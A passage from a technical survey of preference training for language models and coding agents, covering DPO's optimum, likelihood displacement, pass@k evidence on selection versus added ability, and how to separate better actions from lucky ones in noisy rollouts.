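Suppose the log-odds depend only on how clearly the failed test points to a faulty function. Call this clarity $x$, on a scale from 0 to 10, and let $\ell = 0.5x - 3$. The boundary is then at $x = 6$, and the coding agent's situation is at $x = 3.5$. If training adds 2 to the log-odds everywhere, the boundary moves down to $x = 2$, and the agent prefers A in its present situation. If training doubles the log-odds instead, the boundary stays at 6 and the agent becomes more confident on both sides of it. Its odds of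 A to B fall from 2:7 to 4:49, so it makes the same mistake more often.

With greedy decoding, a model switches between A and B only when a situation crosses the boundary. Sampled answers can improve even if no situation crosses it, because a model that already prefers the right action scores better when it takes that action more often. A higher average pass rate from sampling is therefore weak evidence that the boundary has moved.

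### The ideal result of DPO

Take many comparisons of A and B in the same situation, and let $\alpha$ be the share in which A is the chosen side. With $m$ as the DPO margin of A over B, the average loss is

$$L(m) = -\alpha \log \sigma(\beta m) - (1-\alpha) \log \sigma(-\beta m)$$

Its derivative is $\beta\,(\sigma(\beta m) - \alpha)$, which is zero when $\beta m = \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$. The margin is the difference between the new log-odds and those of the reference model, so at the minimum

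$$\frac{\pi(A \mid s)}{\pi(B \mid s)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid s)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a model that optimises DPO perfectly on the true preference frequencies.

For the coding agent, draw one rollout after A and one after B, and keep the pair when exactly one of them passes. A passes and B fails with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The reverse happens with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. A therefore wins 21 decisive pairs for each one that B wins, and the new odds depend on $\beta$ as follows:

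| $\beta$ | Factor on the odds | New odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 | 0.8 to 1 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 1 | 21 | 6 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 441 | 126 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 17 trillion | 5 trillion to 1 |

When $\beta$ is above about 2.4, B remains the more likely action even after perfect training on these pairs. When the two pass rates are nearly equal, $\alpha$ is close to one half and the factor at $\beta = 1$ is close to one. The next section covers this case.

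The rare pairs that B wins have a disproportionate effect on training. Each pair pushes on the parameters with a weight proportional to $\sigma(-\beta m)$, where $m$ is the margin in favour of that pair's chosen side. At the ideal point, each of the 21 pairs in A's favour has a weight of 1/22, and the single pair in B's favour has a weight of 21/22, so the pushes cancel. Without that one pair, training would keep raising the odds of A without limit. Small samples often lack such a pair, since ten decisive pairs all favour A 63% of the time. Chen and colleagues warn that one rater's verdict in favour of an answer does not mean that every rater would agree.

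### How a change spreads, and how the push fades

The formula treats the model's behavior in each situation as separately adjustable, but a language model uses the same parameters in all of them. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that after one training step on a single pair, responses similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely, while the likelihood of unrelated responses hardly changed.

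Training depends on this spillover because each pair contains only one wording of action A, in one program, and the lesson is useful only if it applies to other wordings and programs. The spillover can also go too far. If changing a setting was the wrong choice in nearly all the training pairs, the agent may start rewriting functions even when the setting is at fault. The obvious protection is to include pairs from situations where B is the better action.

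The weight $\sigma(-\beta m)$ sets the size of each push. Rafailov and colleagues designed it to be larger when the model ranks a pair wrongly, and their model degenerated without it. But it measures error relative to the reference model, so it starts at 0.5 for every pair, whether the model already prefers the chosen answer or gives it a thousandth of the rejected answer's probability. With $\beta$ at 1, the coding agent reaches the boundary between A and B when the weight has fallen to 0.22. A pair that starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 reaches its boundary only when the weight has fallen to 0.001, so the push almost vanishes long before the model prefers the chosen answer.

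### Wrongly ranked pairs often stay wrong

Chen and colleagues measured how often models end up on the right side of the boundary using ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. The decision implicit in DPO's objective instead compares each answer's probability with its probability under the reference model, as *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out. If the coding agent's odds of choosing A over B rose from 2:7 to 3:7, the pair would count as correct under DPO, even though the agent would still usually choose B.

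Chen and colleagues found that most of the preference-tuned models they tested had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common preference datasets. Zephyr-7B-DPO had an accuracy of 42% on one dataset, while their formula gave a median of 99% for perfect training across a range of $\beta$. Length explains part of the gap, because people often prefer longer answers, which have lower probabilities, but adjusting for length raised the accuracy to only 54%.

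They then tracked how a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model ranked the pairs as it trained on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless replies. The loss fell steadily, but mostly because the margins widened on pairs the model already ranked correctly. When the loss on held-out data reached its lowest point, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it had ranked wrongly.

A second theorem of theirs explains why. If the reference model's log-odds favour the rejected answer by $c$, the ranking becomes correct only once the loss on that pair falls to

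$$-\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

For A and B, $c$ is 1.25, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the loss has to fall from 0.69 to 0.63. For two whole answers, whose log probabilities are sums over hundreds of tokens, $c$ could easily be 50, and the loss would have to fall below 0.007. The pairs that Chen and colleagues found hardest to learn were indeed much longer than the easy ones. This is another reason to use pairs that share a prefix, since the shared text adds nothing to $c$.

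Their results probably overstate the problem for resampling. The training pairs came from a fixed dataset, whereas resampling uses answers the model has just produced, which Chen and colleagues expect to help. Pang and colleagues also measured gains on GSM8K under greedy decoding, which shows that training can move these boundaries.

A smaller $\beta$ moves more of them. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a fine-tuned Mistral-7B at several values and measured both kinds of accuracy, along with the quality of the answers on AlpacaEval 2:

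| $\beta$ | Pairs correct relative to the reference model | Pairs correct by the model's own probabilities | AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 43.5% | 7.6 |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 14.0 |
| 0.05 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 13.3 |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 16.1 |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 16.3 |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 12.4 |

The last step in the table moved the most pairs across the boundary and made the answers worse. A second model, Tulu-2-7B, degenerated at that setting. Liu and colleagues attribute the damage to extreme changes in the probabilities of particular tokens. Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern during training. Ranking accuracy and answer quality rose together while the model was close to the reference, and then ranking accuracy kept rising as quality fell. *FocalPO* (2025) takes the opposite approach to lowering $\beta$. It focuses training on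 the pairs that the model already ranks correctly, because DPO rarely corrects the wrongly ranked ones.

### When the chosen action becomes less likely too

The DPO loss constrains only the ratio between the probabilities of the two actions in a pair. A coding agent has 6 to 1 odds of taking A over B if it takes A 77% of the time, B 13% and C 10%. It has the same odds if it takes A 6% of the time, B 1% and C 93%, even though A is then less likely than it was before training. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) makes the general point that the loss doesn't control where the remaining probability goes.

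In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen answer's probability. They produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes".

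This happens because of how a model scores words. Each word in the vocabulary has a vector, and its raw score is the inner product of that vector with the model's internal state. Training on a pair pushes the state in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected one's. In an invented two-dimensional example, the vectors are (−1, 0) for "No", (−1.5, 1) for "Never" and (1, 0) for "Yes". Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (0.5, −1). Adding this difference to the state changes the score of "No" by −0.5, that of "Never" by −1.75 and that of "Yes" by +0.5. "No" gains on "Never", as training required, but "Yes" gains on both because subtracting the two negative words' vectors removed the meaning they shared, which was most of their meaning.

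For longer answers, let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, meaning the directions in parameter space that raise each one fastest. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) derives how both probabilities change during training. In DPO the two sides have equal weight, and the result becomes

$$\text{change in } \log \pi(y_w \mid x) \;\propto\; \lVert g_w \rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle$$

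The chosen answer becomes less likely when training against the rejected answer lowers the chosen answer's probability more than training toward the chosen answer raises it.

Razin and colleagues turned a similar expression into a test for training data. Their CHES score replaces the gradients with $H_w$ and $H_l$, the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of each answer:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

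They trained models on groups of 512 pairs, with scores that differed between groups. The higher the score, the more probability the chosen answers lost, while the number of edits separating the two answers barely predicted the loss. High-scoring pairs often had a rejected answer longer than the chosen one. This may be another reason why Hwang and colleagues got their best results from pairs that set a full correct continuation against a single wrong step.

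Training a model to prefer refusals can make it refuse less often. Razin and colleagues had two chat models answer unsafe requests twice, marked refusals as better, and trained the models on the pairs. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so most pairs trained the model to favor one refusal over another. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall. It also raised refusal rates more than the remedy Pang and colleagues used, which adds a term to the loss that directly rewards the chosen answer.

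Displacement is harmful in mathematics because few answers are correct, so most of the probability a correct answer loses goes to wrong ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) gives this as a reason DPO lowered mathematics and reasoning scores in several earlier studies. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes much of the drop in likelihood to a few outlier tokens whose probabilities collapse. Adding a regularising term aimed at such tokens kept the chosen answers at roughly their original likelihood under DPO.

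Group methods have the same weakness. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that under GRPO, correct answers often gained very little probability or lost some. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) analyses the problem in agents that use search tools and finds that it gets worse when failures resemble successes or when the model gave the failures a low probability. The second condition is another reason not to use absurd actions as rejected examples.

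### When the number of pairs decides the result

A model with limited capacity can't satisfy every comparison, so the more frequent ones win. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show how far this can go. Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with one adjustable number $\theta$:

$$\pi_\theta = \frac{1}{e^{\theta} + e^{-\theta} + 1}\left(e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1\right)$$

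The policy starts at $\theta = 0$, with all three responses equally likely. Raising the probability of the first response necessarily lowers that of the second, which is the best. If most of the data compare the first response with the third, DPO raises $\theta$ to make the first more likely than the third, and the average reward drops below its starting value. This happens even though every label is correct and the supply of data is unlimited.

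Whether DPO moves $\theta$ in the right direction depends on the proportions of the three kinds of comparison. When they are equally common, the sign of the loss's derivative shows that DPO correctly lowers $\theta$. Once comparisons of the first and third responses are more than about 3.6 times as common as each of the other two kinds, DPO raises $\theta$ instead. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model would avoid this error because it weights responses by how often the policy produces them.

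*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reports a similar sensitivity, caused here by disagreement among users. In one example, raising one response's share of the data from 0.02 to 0.04 reverses DPO's ranking of two other responses.

A language model has billions of parameters, so its errors should be less severe. But Gopalan and colleagues still improved real models by adding variables to the loss that account for the part of the reward the policy cannot express. Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.4% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro before training on general preference data, 27.1% after training with DPO, and 39.3% after training with their method.

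The number of preference pairs a problem yields depends on how many of its rollouts happen to pass. With eight rollouts, a problem with four passes yields 16 possible pairs, and a problem with one pass yields seven. Drawing a fixed number of pairs per problem removes this imbalance, though some kinds of problem may still be far more common than others.

### Does training add ability or select from what is there?

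If the coding agent learns to take A instead of B, it has become more reliable at something it could already do. Researchers disagree about whether training on a model's own rollouts ever does more than this. The usual test is pass@k with a large *k*. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that if training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k at or below the base model's level, it has moved probability among solutions the base model could already find. If the trained model solves problems that the base model fails with the same large number of samples, training has expanded the set of problems it can solve.

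The best-known result for selection comes from Yue and colleagues (2025). According to the summary in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning raised pass@1, but the base models had higher pass@k when *k* was large. To see how both can happen, suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while average pass@128 falls from 96% to 50%.

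Training on comparisons makes such narrowing likely. Tajwar and colleagues show that methods that lower the probability of bad answers, or learn from fresh samples, tend to concentrate probability on a subset of the good answers, while imitation trains the model to cover all of them. Concentrating on a subset is faster and is useful when only one good answer is needed.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, found narrowing in agents with as few as eight attempts. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 16.3% to 25.6% and lowered its pass@8 from 47.3% to 34.0%. On FrozenLake, another grid puzzle, pass@1 rose from 17.2% to 22.1% and pass@8 fell from 49.2% to 30.7%. But pass@8 on Sokoban rose for two other small models, and both measures rose in the more familiar environments ALFWorld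 and WebShop.

They attribute the collapse to the model's poor understanding of the puzzles. To fix this, they added the coordinates of the pieces to the text and fine-tuned the model on its own games, with the true current and next states filled in. Reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 on Sokoban to 59.8%, higher than the original model's success rate with eight tries. Adding the coordinates alone gave 52.7%. On FrozenLake, the coordinates alone gave only 27.6%, while the full method gave 70.9%. The new ability here came largely from information that the original rollouts lacked.

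Akgül and colleagues looked for selection among individual tokens. They had base models solve 500 MATH problems with greedy decoding, and at each position checked which token a reinforcement-trained version would have ranked first. The two versions disagreed at only 1% to 4% of positions, mainly where the base model was uncertain. Where they disagreed, the trained model's choice was on average the base model's second or third most likely token. The trained model's choice fell outside the base model's top five at no more than about one position in 800.

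In one experiment, they replaced the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed, and accuracy matched the trained model's exactly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because under greedy decoding the procedure must reproduce the trained model's own answer. Two other findings are stronger evidence. Random substitutions did not help, and using the trained model's tokens only at uncertain positions recovered much or all of the gain.

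They also built a cheap training method on this idea. It takes 20 rollouts on each of 50 problems that the base model sometimes solves, then raises or lowers the probability of tokens at uncertain positions according to whether the rollout succeeded, while keeping the model close to its original behaviour everywhere else. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 29.8% to 50.2% on the MATH problems for about $4 of computing, against 49.6% for a GRPO-trained version that cost about $200. When trained on successful rollouts alone, it reached 39.8%. A thousand rollouts can hardly have taught the model much new mathematics, so this is good evidence that selection explains a large part of the usual gain. But the main comparisons use single attempts, so they don't test whether longer training extends the range of problems the model can solve.

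The strongest evidence for added ability comes from a task on which the base model almost always fails. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 1,000 steps and tested it on Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles about who is lying. Averaged over values of *k* from 1 to 32, pass@k ended 71.9 percentage points above the base model's. Mere sharpening of answers that the base model found easily could not produce a gap of that size at every budget up to 32. (The gains of VPPO at 128 attempts are weaker evidence, because the comparison was with GRPO and not with the base model.)

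A base model that fails a puzzle in all 32 tries might still be able to solve it. With a pass rate of 0.1%, it would succeed at least once only 3% of the time in 32 tries, but 99% of the time in 5,000. Some of the rise from near zero may also come from learning the answer format the puzzles require.

The two bodies of evidence are easier to reconcile if we distinguish individual tokens from complete solutions. Suppose a solution depends on ten choices, and the base model makes each one correctly with probability 0.2. Every correct choice may be among its top few tokens, yet it gets all ten right about once in ten million attempts. If training on easier problems raises each probability to 0.8, the model gets all ten right about once in nine attempts. Training has then selected among tokens the base model already ranked highly, and the model can now regularly produce a complete solution that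 it almost never reached before.

Repeated rounds of sampling and training let such changes build up, because each round samples from a better policy than the last. Sheng and colleagues found that sampling was the hard part. They trained the base model to imitate only the rollouts from the final step, both correct and incorrect. On Knights and Knaves, it scored within 0.9 points of the model that had gone through all 1,000 steps.

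The same process can also remove alternatives that later rounds need. With $\beta$ at 0.5, ideal training brings the coding agent's odds of choosing A over B to 126 to 1. If a setting really is at fault in a later task and the odds there have shifted to the same level, the agent will try B in fewer than one rollout in a hundred, and it will need about 380 rollouts to have a 95% chance of trying B at least once.

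## Ambiguous and high-variance cases: telling a better action from a lucky one

The coding agent's better action is easy to identify because action A passes the test seven times as often as action B. When two actions have closer success rates, or when the result depends heavily on luck, the worse action can succeed more often in a few rollouts, and training then reinforces it as strongly as it would the better one.

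### Three sources of variation

Resampling relies on the model taking different actions on repeated attempts at a task, which can lead to different results. For example, the coding agent repairs the function on one attempt and changes a setting on the next.

The same action can also lead to different outcomes. A command that downloads a software library might work in the morning and time out in the afternoon. The outcome can vary with the model's later steps too, as it does after action A. More rollouts help because their average tends to get closer to the action's true pass rate.

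Finally, judges can disagree about which outcome is better. Given two working repairs to a program, one programmer may prefer the short patch and another the longer rewrite that will be easier to maintain. Sampling more rollouts can't settle this disagreement, and asking more judges only shows how many prefer each repair.

Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, measured how much of the variation comes from the environment. Let $R$ be the result of an attempt (1 for a success, 0 for a failure) and $\omega$ everything random outside the model, such as which tool calls fail. The variance of the result then splits in two:

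$$\text{Var}(R) = \text{Var}_\omega\big(E[R \mid \omega]\big) + E_\omega\big[\text{Var}(R \mid \omega)\big]$$

The first term is the variation between lucky and unlucky environments, and Sakib calls its share of the total the luck share. In the experiment, a 2-billion-parameter agent handled customer orders through simulated tools, and each tool call had a 25% chance of a fault. The agent attempted each of 16 tasks eight times under each of eight fixed fault patterns. The luck share was 0.33 to 0.38 before training and 0.44 to 0.53 after. The rest includes skill, but also cases where a fault hurts one course of action more than another.

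### Why the signal peaks near a 50% pass rate

If a task nearly always passes or nearly always fails, one more result gives the trainer little information. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) quantify this in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* with four measures of the training signal, all of which peak at a pass rate of 50%. The table gives each measure's values for eight rollouts, where *p* is the pass rate and *k* is the number of passes.

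| Measure | Formula | 4 of 8 pass | 2 of 8 pass | 1 of 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one result, in bits | $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Chance that a group of eight contains both a pass and a failure | $1-p^8-(1-p)^8$ | 99% | 90% | 66% |
| Average squared advantage | $k(8-k)/49$ | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Number of pass–failure pairs | $k(8-k)$ | 16 | 12 | 7 |

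The third row uses leave-one-out advantages, which compare each result with the average of the other seven. This row differs from the fourth only by a constant, so the four measures are less independent than they look. The peak is also broad, since a group with three or five passes still has 15 pairs, 94% of the maximum.

Experiments with DPO support avoiding problems with extreme pass rates. In *HS-STAR*, Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025) estimated Qwen2.5-3B's pass rate on each training problem from 100 samples. Training only on problems with pass rates between 12.5% and 87.5% did 0.2 points better than training on all of them, while training only on the easier or only on the harder problems did much worse. Their practical method draws three samples per problem and spends the rest of the sampling budget on problems that seem to be in the middle. It beat the best alternative by 1.4 to 2.2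 points on three models.

### Replaying prefixes to reach 50%

Zhu and colleagues don't only select suitable tasks. Their method, Prefix Sampling, makes hard tasks easier and easy tasks harder by starting new attempts partway through old ones:

1. Sample eight attempts at each task, and drop the task if all of them pass or all fail.
2. If only one or two passed, save the opening of a successful attempt. If six or seven passed, save the opening of a failed one.
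3. Replay the saved opening and let the current model continue from there eight times.
4. Train on the continuations only. The replayed text gets neither credit nor blame.
5. Adjust the length of the openings. If continuations of successful openings pass less than 47% of the time, make those openings longer; if they pass more than 53% of the time, make them shorter. For failed openings, do the reverse.

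For an agent, replaying means repeating the saved actions to restore the files and tool outputs to their earlier state. This can fail if a tool behaves randomly.

The method mainly saves training time. On SWE-bench Verified, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached the ordinary method's best score 2.01 times as fast, in 66 hours instead of 133. It peaked at 0.295, compared with 0.274 for the ordinary method. The 32-billion-parameter model trained 1.55 times as fast but peaked slightly lower, at 0.422 compared with 0.426. On the 2025 AIME, two smaller models also trained faster and peaked at about the same scores as with the ordinary method. Zhu and colleagues measured the variation between evaluations but not between training runs, so the 14-billion-parameter model's higher peak could be due to chance.

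Helping with hard tasks and handicapping easy ones both sped up training. On mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter model needed 211 steps to reach its best training score without replay, 186 when the method only helped with hard tasks, and 110 when it also handicapped easy ones. When the method did both but fixed every opening at half the attempt, the model needed 131 steps.

The method reaches a 50% pass rate only on average. After replay, 29% of groups had three to five passes, up from 19%, and 27% were all passes or all failures, down from 51%. If every replayed task had a true pass rate of 50%, 71% of groups would have three to five passes and fewer than 1% would be all passes or all failures. Many openings must therefore nearly determine the result.

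Replay also teaches only the steps that come after the saved opening. If that opening includes the coding agent's choice of A, the new attempts train the agent only on the steps that follow A. They don't make it more likely to choose A, because the replayed choice gets no credit. To teach the choice itself, the replay has to stop just before the agent makes it.

### A strong signal can point the wrong way

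A 50% pass rate can mean that one action always works and another never does, with the model taking each half the time. It can also mean that every action works half the time. Each of the four measures has the same value in both cases, because they depend only on the results, not on what caused them.

Suppose action X succeeds 55% of the time and action Y 45%. If we draw one rollout of each and keep the pair only when exactly one succeeds, X wins with probability 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025 and Y with probability 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025. Y wins 40% of the kept pairs. Even with 11 kept pairs, Y wins the majority about a quarter of the time.

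The number of rollouts needed to tell two actions apart grows with the inverse square of the difference between their pass rates. To detect a difference at the 5% significance level with 80% power (an 80% chance of finding it), each action needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

rollouts, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two pass rates. For X and Y this is about 390 each. For the coding agent's actions A and B, with pass rates of 70% and 10%, the same formula gives about seven.

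Unlimited data would show which action is better, but DPO would then exaggerate the difference. X wins 1.49 pairs for each one that Y wins, and in the formula for DPO's ideal result, a $\beta$ of 0.1 raises that ratio to the tenth power. This multiplies the odds of choosing X by about 55, so a model that began by choosing X and Y equally often would choose X 98% of the time, though its pass rate would rise only from 50% to 54.8%.

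Comparing many actions makes luck more important. Take ten actions that each succeed half the time and try each of them four times. The chance that at least one passes all four is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{16}\right)^{10} \approx 0.48$$

On average, the best-looking action passes 86% of its trials, although its true pass rate is 50%. Using the same rollouts to choose an action and estimate its pass rate therefore overstates how good it is. Estimating the pass rate from fresh rollouts removes this bias, and four more would usually be enough to show that an action only looked perfect.

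A noisy checker can create a contrast where none exists. Sakib's second experiment randomly marked 10% of the agent's successes as failures. In a group of eight successes, the chance that some but not all are marked as failures is 57%, and the measured share was 56%. With a single false failure, GRPO gives that correct attempt an advantage of −2.47 and each of the others +0.35. Because these errors are random, they tend to average out, unlike checker errors that recur every time.

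### One lucky success against six out of seven

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough*, found the same problem in GiGPO, a variant of GRPO for agents that updates the model's weights by comparing the results of actions taken from the same state. In one example from ALFWorld, the agent took one action seven times and succeeded six times, and took another action once and succeeded. GiGPO gives each success an advantage of about +0.38 and the failure −2.65. The advantages for the first action therefore add up to −0.38, while the second action gets +0.38. Such lopsided comparisons become more common as the policy improves and concentrates on fewer actions. During training, the share of compared states where they occurred rose from 9% to 28%.

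The proposed remedy, ECPO, has two parts. It first pulls each action's average result towards the average of the whole group:

$$\tilde\mu = \frac{n\,\bar G + \kappa\,\mu}{n + \kappa}$$

Here *n* is the number of times the agent took the action, $\bar G$ is the action's average result, $\mu$ is the group's average, and $\kappa$ is set to 2. The method then multiplies the advantages by a weight close to the share of variation in results that the choice of action explains.

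In the ALFWorld example, it is the weight that prevents the mistake. The averages move from 1.00 and 0.86 to 0.92 and 0.86, so the lucky action still comes out ahead. It always would, because pulling an action towards the group's average can't move it to the other side of that average. ECPO next divides by the spread of the adjusted averages, which undoes most of the reduction. But the choice of action explains only 2% of the variation in results, and the weight reduces the lucky action's advantage from 1.34 to about 0.03. (In the experiments, the weight had a minimum of 0.5 at some states, where the protection would be weaker.)

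With Qwen2.5-1.5B, ECPO raised success over GiGPO from 87.5% to 92.7% on ALFWorld and from 64.6% to 71.9% on WebShop. The gains were smaller for the 7-billion-parameter model, at 1.1 and 2.3 points respectively. Either part of the correction alone gave the smaller model a little under 90% on ALFWorld. With four attempts per task instead of eight, GiGPO scored only 71.9% on ALFWorld and ECPO 76.6%. Doubling the attempts thus added about 16 points, three times as much as the correction, but the correction adds almost no computation.

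### Lessons written after bad luck

The opposite danger is a good action that fails by chance. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this with written lessons, which some agents store after a task and read before the next one. The experiment changed only the model's prompt, not its weights, so it can't show how much damage training on the same failures would do.

Each of 256 invented situations had a recurring task and two tools. In a log of 180 to 365 past runs per tool, one tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. An agent then used one of the tools in a scripted run with an assigned outcome, either success or failure. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson, the full log and the last result, and chose a tool for the next run.

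After the better tool failed by chance, the models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when they had read the lesson about that failure, and 0.4% of the time when they had read an irrelevant note instead. A lucky success of the worse tool had almost no such effect (0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 0.5). These figures are averages over 11 models, which differed widely. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39% of the time after reading the lesson, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

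Not all of these choices are clear mistakes. In half of the situations, the log included no information about whether failures were independent of each other, so a recent failure could be a sign that the tool had broken. The effect was 18 points in those situations, compared with 4 points where the log included a statement that failures were independent.

Nakayashiki suggests, without having tested it, that the instruction for writing lessons after a failure is partly to blame. The instruction is to explain why the attempt failed, which implies that something was wrong with it. Adding a request to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand lowered the rate of worse choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using one neutral instruction after both successes and failures, with the option of saying that nothing needs to change, lowered it to 3.1%.

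Resampling after a failure similarly assumes that the failed action was a poor one. But about 9% of the coding agent's failures (0.06 out of 0.70) follow action A, the real fix. If the program treats the failed action as the rejected side and looks only for alternatives that pass, it will sometimes train the agent against A. It should therefore also sample new rollouts of the failed action.

### More rollouts, or the same luck for both actions

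More rollouts are the most direct remedy, but 390 per action takes too much compute for most close comparisons. It takes less compute to run a few rollouts of each action first and continue only where the result is promising but uncertain.

In a simulator, the trainer can also expose every attempt to the same random events. For example, a server can be set to fail on its third request for both actions. If these events account for a third of the variance and affect both actions equally, sharing them reduces the 390 rollouts to about 260.

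Sakib trained agents this way, with three runs per method. Final success under tool faults was 66.8%, compared with 61.8% when each attempt had its own random faults, and the difference was positive in all three pairs of runs. But the method missed Sakib's preregistered criterion for faster learning, because one pair showed no gain on that measure. When attempts share the same faults, a bad pattern can also make all of them fail. All attempts had the same outcome in just over half of the groups, compared with about 13% when faults were not shared.

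### Soft labels and margins

A soft label records how strongly the evidence favours an action. If X wins 60% of its comparisons with Y, the loss gives a weight of 0.6 to "X is better" and 0.4 to "Y is better". If the label accounts for sample size, this stops a small, one-sided sample from pushing up the model's odds of choosing X over Y without limit. But it doesn't stop DPO from exaggerating a slight advantage, because a soft label of 0.6 has the same optimum as training on unlimited pairs of which X wins 60%.

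The exaggeration shrinks if the probability of each label depends on the size of the difference. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) gives each answer a score $U$ between 0 and 1. The better answer is marked as chosen with probability $\sigma\big(U(y_w) - U(y_l)\big)$, as in Setlur and colleagues' theorem but with scores in place of advantages. Ideally, DPO then multiplies the odds of choosing the better answer over the worse one by $\exp\big((U(y_w)-U(y_l))/\beta\big)$. With pass rates as the scores and $\beta$ at 0.1, the factor is 2.7 for X against Y and about 400 for A against B. A model that started undecided would choose X 73% of the time, while the coding agent would still come to prefer A strongly. Here too, the odds have no limit if the program always marks the higher-scoring answer as chosen.

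Mohsin and colleagues sampled solutions to mathematics problems with eight different strategies, and a 7-billion-parameter judge model scored each solution. Across seven base models, training raised the accuracy of choosing the best strategy from 35–46% to 68–78%, and accuracy on the problems by up to 6.6 points. Graded scores may explain only some of the gain, because the training had several other parts.

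They also kept close comparisons to teach the model fine distinctions. In their second stage of training, a quarter of the pairs differed in score by less than 0.15. Keeping these pairs makes sense if the scores are accurate, but a difference that small may just be noise in the judge's scoring.

### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Noise-robust losses assume that some labels are wrong. One version corrects for a known share $\epsilon$ of reversed labels. With $L(w,l)$ as the DPO loss for a pair as labelled and $L(l,w)$ as the loss with the label reversed, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it as

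$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,L(w,l) - \epsilon\,L(l,w)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

At $\epsilon = 0.4$ the two losses have weights of 3 and −2, so a few unusual pairs can have a large effect. At 0.5 the labels contain no information, and the denominator is zero.

This correction works when the judge is careless, but not when X and Y are close in quality. If the trainer treats the 40% of comparisons that Y won as reversed labels, the corrected loss behaves on average as though X had won every time, and the ideal odds of X become infinite. The trainer can't determine from the labels alone whether X is clearly better and the labels are unreliable, or X is only slightly better.

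Other methods look for the individual pairs that are wrong. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each pair a weight from 1 (trust the label) through ½ (ignore it) to 0 (reverse it). They also prove a limit on what any such method can do. Let $d$ be the log-odds of the true preference. If a label is as likely to be reversed as not, the best possible test for a reversal is wrong with probability

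$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{|d|}}$$

For X and Y this is again 40%. By their theorem, one label per pair is enough to find all the reversals among 10,000 pairs if the odds on every pair are above about 10,000 to 1, but finding them all becomes practically impossible if many of the pairs are close.

When Luo and colleagues reversed 10% to 30% of the labels in a language model's training data, their method's win rate did not fall as the share of reversed labels grew. The win rate roughly matched that of the best existing method. But because the method reverses labels that strongly contradict the rest of the data, it can also reverse correct labels for genuine exceptions. If changing a setting is the right choice in only a few of the coding agent's tasks, the method may reverse the correct labels on pairs from those tasks.

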